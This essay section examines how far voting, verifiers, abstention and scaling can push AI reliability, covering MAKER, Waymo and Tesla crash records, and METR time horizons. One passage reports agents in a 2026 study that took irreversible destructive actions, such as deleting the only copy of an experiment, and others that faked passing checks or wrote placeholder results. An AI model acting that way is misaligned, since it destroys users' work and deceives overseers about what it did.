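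A panel's accuracy is also limited because choosing among its answers can't help with a question that every member gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the share of such questions for up to 67 models from 21 providers. It was 5.2% in mathematics, 7.9% in programming and 12.7% in science questions without multiple-choice options, so no vote could have reached 99% accuracy on these tests. The mathematics figure comes from only 17 of 330 problems. Errors in the answer keys could also inflate these shares, so the true limit on accuracy may be somewhat higher.

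Scaling may make voting among models less effective. Voting depends on the models failing on different questions, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest result in favour of voting comes from a task where errors were close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. When earlier researchers had leading models write out all the moves, success fell to zero beyond about six disks.

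Their system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call gives the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the last move, and the model returns the next move and the position after it. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move. It discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such replies were often confused. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for shorter replies but about 1 in 10 for very long ones.

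If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the chance that a step comes out right is:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 99.9%, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

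MAKER used a lead of three votes and made every move correctly. A lead of four would take about a third more computation and cut the error rate another thousandfold, adding three nines of reliability. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation for a task with s steps grows as s × ln(s), barely faster than the number of steps. The p^n formula still applies, but voting makes the error rate per step so small that the compounding no longer matters.

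Meyerson and colleagues checked how independent the errors were by running 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Before the system discarded the suspicious replies, far more steps also had two wrong votes in a row than chance would produce.

The result depends heavily on the task. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and they acknowledge that a program of a few lines solves the puzzle without a language model. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one at every step. The steps have to be tiny, because the chance that two calls agree shrinks with each extra move they cover, so the cost of running the model grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Most office work doesn't come with a known strategy and a list of a million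 small, similar steps. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with agents that split up a multiplication problem themselves, but left the general case to future work.

### Less regular tasks

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes far fewer moves than MAKER's puzzle, but some moves are much harder than others. The models hardly ever made mistakes on most steps, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting made errors on those few steps certain. One wrong move ruined the run, because each call received only the current position and the model could not detect an earlier mistake.

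Their solution gives up some of the isolation. When quick votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, which can expose a bad move because it leads nowhere. The system then compares several overlapping plans. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle this way with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves. It had failed beyond 11 pieces, or 143 moves, when working strictly one step at a time. Even the improved result is far short of a million moves. The hard steps were largely different for each model, so mixing models might help more here than it did with the legal questions.

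Majority voting can fail to make a system reliable when the errors occur in a step that isn't voted on. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, in 196 calls. A worker model did each small calculation three times and returned the majority value, while a single driver model kept track of the intermediate results. The calculations were mostly right. When runs failed, it was overwhelmingly because the driver carried a value forward wrongly, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix them.

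On planning tasks, a model can even produce the same wrong plan every time. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models propose many workflows, such as which tools to call in which order, and selected the most common one. With Qwen3.5-9B, a second run chose the same wrong workflow on 24 of 25 tasks. A correct workflow was often among the candidates, but it wasn't the most common.

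### Checking instead of voting

A verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once, while voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a perfect verifier would have scored 14 points more than the vote.

Checking answers is only useful if it is easier than producing them, which it often is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a person a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, finding a mathematical proof may take years, while checking it means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. In a formal language such as Lean, the statement and the proof are both computer code, and a proof checker tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. It rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing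 the proof sounds. The mathematician has to trust that the checker works and that the code states the intended theorem, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 10% of its attempts at a theorem, so that it needs ten attempts on average. Its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, reaches 90% after 22 attempts, 99% after 44 and 99.9% after 66. Each further nine takes another 22 attempts, whereas with scaling it multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor. If every attempt fails, the user gets no proof rather than a false one. Like voting, the method is still limited by the model's ability, since more attempts won't help if the model can't prove the theorem.

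Test suites do the same for programs, which is one reason coding is among the areas where models are most useful. They are less complete than proof checkers because they test only some of the inputs a program might receive.

### When the check is incomplete

Imagine a test suite that passes every correct program but also 1% of the faulty ones. How many faulty programs get through depends on how good the model is:

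| Correct attempts | Faulty programs among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 50% |

A strong model's programs are correct 90% of the time, and those that pass the test suite are correct 99.9% of the time. For a weak model, or a strong one on a very hard problem, half of the programs that pass are wrong. Making more attempts doesn't change these shares, because it produces proportionally more faulty programs that pass as well as more correct ones. Adding independent tests that catch other faults does raise the share of passing programs that are correct.

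A proof checker gives almost no false passes of this kind, but it can only check the statement it receives. If someone mistypes a theorem so that it covers only numbers greater than 3 and less than 2, a proof is easy and worthless because no such numbers exist. A person still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

Checks of an agent's final result miss damage done along the way. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs and found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Other agents faked a passing check or wrote placeholder results, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to catch this.

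Where no complete check exists, another model can act as the verifier, but it will make mistakes of its own. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and none found it in more than a third of them. They then trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes, and used it to choose the best of several attempts:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice | Failures removed |
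|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biology data) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

Even the best of these results adds only about a quarter of a nine, and Terminal-Bench has just 89 tasks. But Scout, with 4 billion parameters, did better than much larger models at the same job, so specialized training can matter more than size for this skill.

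Additional review can help, but it can also do harm. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a reviewer agent that caught an error in letter case before submission, but it also reports that extra verification on another task broke a working virtual machine.

### Recovering with help from the environment

A check is more useful during a task than at the end, because the agent still has time to fix mistakes. Rahman and colleagues compared agents that repaired software with agents that did other command-line work. The software-repair agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but solved 72% of their tasks. The other agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of theirs.

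The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can use a failing test to detect that its change doesn't work, often to find the cause, and then to confirm the fix. An agent configuring a server may detect that something has gone wrong but have no way to find out how to fix it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared different tasks instead of taking the tests away from the coding agents. If the computer-use tasks were harder, that would account for some of the gap.

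Without such feedback, when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. In software repair, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. In 84% of failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step showed no sign of the failure.

Evidence of an error isn't enough if nothing forces the agent to use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs, mainly because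 many of the faults were in a plan that the agents would have followed again. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often teams use such evidence successfully, but it suggests that a test that blocks the next step is more useful than a warning in a log.

### Declining to answer

A system that can't correct its doubtful answers can still withhold them. This lowers the error rate among the answers it gives, but leaves some cases for somebody else. Kohli's nine judges give a worked example. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items:

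| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the majority | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 28% |
| Answer only if all nine agree | 319 | 290 | 29 | 9.1% |

The stricter policy cuts the error rate by two-thirds, but it withholds 430 right answers to stop 251 wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. The business in the opening example saves $5 on each automated reply and pays $50 to fix each wrong one, so it would lose $9,000 by answering everything and make $145 by answering only when the judges agree. If each error cost $50,000, both policies would lead to ruinous losses.

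Shared errors limit abstention as well as voting. If nine judges of this quality made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time instead of 90.9%. All nine judges agreed on the 29 wrong answers as well as the 290 correct ones, so no stricter rule about agreement can remove the mistakes.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability on all ten benchmarks, and more right answers on nine. On the tenth, a very hard exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and left 5.5 more unanswered. Much of the improvement on that exam came from cases where the models disagreed and the panel gave no answer.

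InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* tried six layers of verification on a system that extracts records from documents. Voting and self-correction only held back doubtful records and didn't recover accuracy. Fixed rules worked better as checks than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many good records the system produced. The article recommends replacing generated answers with direct lookups where possible, and measuring how many usable records a system delivers as well as how accurate they are. A team that measures only accuracy can report excellent results by withholding most of its output.

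Predictable failures can make abstention easier. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds that the few remaining errors of very accurate models follow systematic patterns. Voting works poorly against such errors because they recur on every attempt. But if a developer can describe the inputs that cause them, a simple rule can send those inputs to a person or an ordinary program.

### Does this count as scaling alone?

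None of these methods is scaling in the narrow sense. Voting over repeated answers from one model is scaling in the broad sense, because it adds test-time compute and uses no outside knowledge of which answer is right. So scaling in the broad sense includes the 97.2% and 99.1% accuracy calculated for voting, but also the limit set by errors that the model repeats.

MAKER's votes fall within the broad sense, but the researchers supplied its strategy, division into steps and rules for discarding replies, which fall outside it. Without the division into steps, the votes would have been of little use. Verifiers and human reviewers are outside the broad sense by definition. The feedback that rescued the coding agents came mostly from tests and error messages, which are outside checks even when the agent runs the tests without being told to.

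Scaling still affects how well outside checks work. With a perfect verifier, a model that succeeds on 50% of attempts needs three or four more attempts to add each nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), while a model that succeeds on 10% needs 22. An imperfect verifier lets through fewer wrong answers when fewer of the attempts are wrong. Developers can therefore get high reliability from a moderately reliable model if a good check exists. For work without one, such as judging what an advertiser may be told, they depend much more on the model's own error rate.

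## What does self-driving show about the last errors?

Driving is the longest-running test of whether engineers can take a learned system from usually right to almost never wrong. In the United States, about one person dies in a crash for every 100 million miles driven. Human drivers therefore complete about 99.999999% of miles without a death, which is eight nines of reliability, and a self-driving car has to be that reliable just to match them.

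### From demonstrations to driverless taxis

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with a computer steering for about 98% of the distance, while a person worked the accelerator and brake. In 2007 six driverless vehicles finished a 60-mile course through a mock town in a contest held by the US military's research agency. Google began its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip.

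Waymo has grown quickly since then. In early 2023 it reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). By September 2026 its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates for each city add up to more than 3,600 cars (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Its cars drove an average of 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

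Tesla started later, launching in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). It began removing the observers in January 2026. In its best week by mid-October, its cars covered 558,000 driverless miles, a seventh of Waymo's average. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, but not all of them are in service, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

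### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

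Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, the data are public, and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers. A 95% reduction from the human crash rate, which was already very low, is a gain of about 1.3 nines.

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Because Waymo's count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

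The reported reduction in serious crashes has risen over time, but this could easily be luck rather than learning. The reduction was 85% in a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo then reported 92% at 170 million miles and, in June, 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The current figure is 95%. Under the current human benchmark, each of the last three percentages corresponds to about three serious crashes. The percentage rose from 92% to 95% because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without adding to that count. At its earlier rate, it would have had about 1.8 more serious crashes, and the chance of having none was about 17%. The reduction in all injury crashes stayed at 82% throughout.

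Some of the remaining crashes may be impossible to prevent through better driving. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't assign fault, but a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

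The percentage reduction also depends on the human crash rate in each city. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though Waymo's rate is lower in Phoenix.

The comparison needs some care because it covers only surface streets, in cities without much snow, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars doesn't explain much, though. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Robotaxis also often have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).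 But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and they deployed in Waymo's own vehicles at a rate 95% below the human rate.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving until 2022, describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) summarises his claim as being that each additional nine takes roughly the same engineering effort, so going from 90% to 99% takes about as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

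Equal effort per nine sounds much more hopeful than a power law. Three nines would take three times as much effort as one, whereas under a power law with β = 0.35, each additional nine requires about 720 times as much data.

Both can be true if the data grow exponentially while the effort stays the same. Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from one million in early 2023 to 271 million in June 2026, a tenfold increase about every 16 months. If we use those miles as a rough stand-in for training data and assume β = 0.35, each nine requires just under three tenfold increases, which would take nearly four years at that rate. An engineer would experience a constant amount of work per nine, even though each nine used 720 times the data of the last.

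This can't continue for long. Another nine would bring the total to about 195 billion miles, or 6% of what Americans drive in a year. The nine after that would need 141 trillion miles, which is what Americans drive in 44 years. At that point, each nine could take equal effort only if the improvement came from something other than more miles.

Karpathy's claim also covers more than scaling. Engineering effort includes new sensors, better labels and redesigned networks, so a company could keep adding nines by changing its methods each time. The claim is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and nobody seems to have published how much effort each nine took at Tesla or Waymo. Waymo's crash record is too coarse to test the claim. With β = 0.35, the 60% growth in miles from 170 to 271 million would lower the crash rate by only about 15%, which would hardly show in a cumulative, rounded percentage.

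### Scaling laws for robots and cars

A direct test would vary the data and compute and measure how often the machine fails. For robots in general, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that performance followed power laws and improved notably faster than in language tasks. One earlier study it lists measured exponents between 0.446 and 0.844 for the number of different objects and environments in the training data. If failures kept falling at those rates, cutting them tenfold would take 15 to 174 times as many objects or environments.

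Those exponents are much better than the ones for language, but they describe robots that still fail often. Sartor and Thompson call current performance "moderate-to-poor", so the measurements mostly concern the first nine of reliability. Only 13% of the papers included any scaling study, and the results on compute all came from one paper. The review included studies with as few as three data points. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit three points even if the law is wrong.

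The most relevant study for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The researchers trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. Given the last five seconds of a scene, each model predicted how up to eight road users, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds.

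The loss fell as a power law in compute. For the best results, the number of parameters should grow as compute^0.63 and the number of training examples as compute^0.44, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 4.3 times larger and train on 2.8 times as much data. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving data are mostly dull stretches such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

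A model that is better at predicting what a person did next may not be a better driver, because a driver's small errors change the situation it faces a moment later. Several earlier studies had found that forecasting scores didn't correlate with driving scores. To test this, the Waymo researchers gave each model brief extra training on following a route, then had it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, choosing a new action ten times a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as pre-training compute rose, in much the same way as the forecasting loss did.

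This is good evidence that scaling improves driving as well as forecasting, because the researchers changed only the scale, whereas the earlier studies compared systems that differed in many ways. But it doesn't give an exponent for crashes, because a car that waits too long at a junction counts as a failure, as does one that hits a cyclist. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that their compute range, a little over a factor of 100, is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving results.

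All the curves fitted better with a constant added, so the loss and the failures may have a floor above zero. But the researchers think this floor comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the basic scene descriptions given to the models. If so, richer information from the sensors would lower it.

They also found that models that learned only from watching other road users could predict the Waymo car's own movements fairly well, and that ten miles of watching were worth two or three miles of demonstration. Every car that passes a Waymo is then a source of training data, although the test used recordings from Waymo's own vehicles, so data from other sources might be worth less.

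### Proving that failures are rare

Even if a system is reliable enough, its developer still has to show that it is. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. So if a system has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

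Showing 99% reliability therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes 300,000. Each additional nine requires ten times as many trials, whatever the scaling exponent is.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driving. It put the human fatality rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

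Driving RAND's 275 million miles takes about 16 months at Waymo's mid-2026 pace, and the company has already driven 271.3 million in total. But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Showing that a fleet is ten times safer than human drivers would take at least 2.75 billion miles, or more than 13 years at Waymo's current pace.

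In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that is true, by the same rule the true rate could be as high as 7.9 incidents per million miles. Human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so the claim couldn't show that Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers.

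The later record isn't long enough either. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's reading of the NHTSA reports, counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes in nearly two million miles up to September, including one that put somebody in hospital. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, but companies must report even minor contact, so the figure can't be compared with the rates in Waymo's table. At the Austin rate, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance. These figures don't yet support the title's claim that the cars are less safe than humans, or Tesla's confidence in them.

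Developers also keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an older version provide little evidence about a new one, which could have a fault that the old one didn't. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the 271 million miles aren't a test of the software now on the road.

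Simulation can replace some of this testing. Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a child running out between parked cars, occurs once every ten million miles, and a car handles it wrongly 1% of the time. That causes one failure per billion miles, and ruling out a higher rate on the road would take three billion miles without a failure. In a simulator, 300 successful runs of the situation would be enough. But the developer has to know how often the situation occurs, the simulated child has to behave like a real one, and somebody has to have thought of the situation. The last condition is the hardest to meet for rare cases.

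Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less informative, because any sober driver who doesn't speed will avoid many crashes that speeding and drunk drivers start. Neither result covers mistakes that people don't make, because the simulations only reconstructed human crashes.

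### What closed the gap?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on surface streets in the cities it has chosen. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage came from data and compute.

The first evidence for relying on data and compute is the scaling study, where failures in the simulator fell when only scale changed. The best models were also small, which leaves room for larger ones on a car's own computer. Waymo's expansion into 14 cities suggests that what its system learns in one place carries over to others. Tesla relies on this argument more heavily. Before the Austin launch, Elon Musk called its technology "a general solution that works anywhere", according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

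But Waymo's cars had a lot of help. They carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the data come only from urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The service areas in Herger's list total about 1,500 square miles, less than 0.05% of the country's land, though Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five cities in October (Lambert, 2026). Limiting where the cars drive removes part of the long tail, since a car that never leaves Phoenix doesn't have to drive on snow.

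Even the scaling study depended on this help. Its models received the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the position of every nearby road user from the car's other systems, instead of working these out from raw camera images. The study therefore shows what scaling adds to good sensors and the software that interprets their data, but not whether scaling could replace them.

When a Waymo car meets something unusual, it can request more information from remote staff, which Waymo says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Requesting help is a form of abstention, and it works better for a car than for a chatbot because a car can often stop safely while it waits. Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the car themselves. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue without help.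 None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving.

Comparing the two companies gives some evidence against data volume as the main cause. Tesla's customers had driven over six billion miles with its supervised system by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That is 22 times Waymo's driverless total. If both companies used the same recipe and β were 0.35, Tesla's error rate would be about a third of Waymo's. Yet Tesla removed its observers more than five years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and its service is still much smaller. But the companies also differ in their sensors, maps, caution and business plans, and Tesla may not train on every mile its customers drive. Regulations that vary from city to city have also slowed its expansion.

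So the gap closed through a combination of scaling, richer inputs, a narrower task and help from remote staff. By the definitions used here, that isn't scaling alone in either sense, since the staff are an outside check and the sensors and maps supply information that more training on camera images might not. This doesn't prove that scaling alone would have failed. Tesla's cars, which rely on cameras and use far less detailed maps, are the closest thing to a test of that. If they had injury crashes at Waymo's rate, they would have 40 in about 60 million driverless miles, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Driving that far would take two years at their best weekly pace so far.

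## What do forecasters and critics of scaling conclude?

AI agents that write software or do research have no equivalent of the crash records that let us compare self-driving cars with human drivers, so most forecasts about them start from a chart by METR. It plots the length of task that agents can complete against each model's release date. Optimists and critics mostly accept the data but disagree about whether the chart describes real work and what it implies for high reliability.

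### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade each one as passed or failed. Skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. Agents then attempt every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

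success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β now sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
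| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. Its interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

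A time horizon mixes capability with reliability. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.6 was also inconsistent on longer tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

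### A trend in time

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those for tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

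The chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't measure the effect of scale. Developers changed their methods throughout the period, most obviously when they introduced reasoning models in 2024. Training compute grew about fivefold a year both before and after 2024, but the growth of horizons sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, so horizons don't depend on training compute alone. Some of the speed-up may still come from scaling in the broad sense, since developers also spent much more on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning. But the trend doesn't show what the same methods would achieve with more resources, and it could slow down if methods improved more slowly.

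### How long would another nine take?

The trend looks very promising under the half-life formula, which assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. When failures are rare, the failure rate on a task of fixed length is inversely proportional to the half-life, so each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in failures, takes a tenfold longer half-life, or 3.3 doublings. That would take about a year at 3.6 months per doubling, about ten months at the fastest of METR's doubling times and 21 months at the slowest. The earlier estimate for training compute alone was nearly five years.

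METR's logistic curve leads to a less hopeful conclusion. The table shows the success rate on one-hour tasks, starting from a 12-hour horizon that grows tenfold a year. The figures for METR's curve are based on an assumed 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which gives a slope β of about 0.6, and this slope stays fixed.

| | Constant risk | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 94.4% | 81% |
| After one year | 99.4% | 94.5% |
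| After two years | 99.94% | 98.5% |
| After three years | 99.994% | 99.6% |

On METR's curve, each additional nine of reliability takes about 20 months. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow roughly the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, which amounts to keeping the slope fixed. Both columns are extrapolations, and the constant-risk assumption already fits the data poorly. Still, 20 months per nine would be fast compared with progress in self-driving.

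### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

For the same agent, the constant-risk formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes and METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. METR's curve is very sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. In an analysis of its own method, METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A METR curve with those two values gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly 12 times the original 20 seconds.

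A direct measurement would need many more tasks. By the rule used for driving tests, showing 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Each attempt would need a different task of similar length, and the suite contains only 228 tasks in total. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. If 1% of the tasks were broken, an agent that never made a mistake would only just reach 99%.

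The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five staff guesses within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human times. These errors tend to lower the 80% horizon, because some tasks are harder than their recorded length suggests, and an agent's failures on them count against it at the shorter length. METR's rough correction raises the horizon by 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible.

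The time a task takes a person may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent that fails some half-hour tasks may also fail two-minute tasks almost as often, so a long horizon doesn't guarantee reliability on short tasks.

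### Weaker results on judgement

METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can grade, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up it measured after reasoning models arrived may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

In November 2026 METR tested this more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models kept improving exponentially on some measures but did worse where judgement mattered, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

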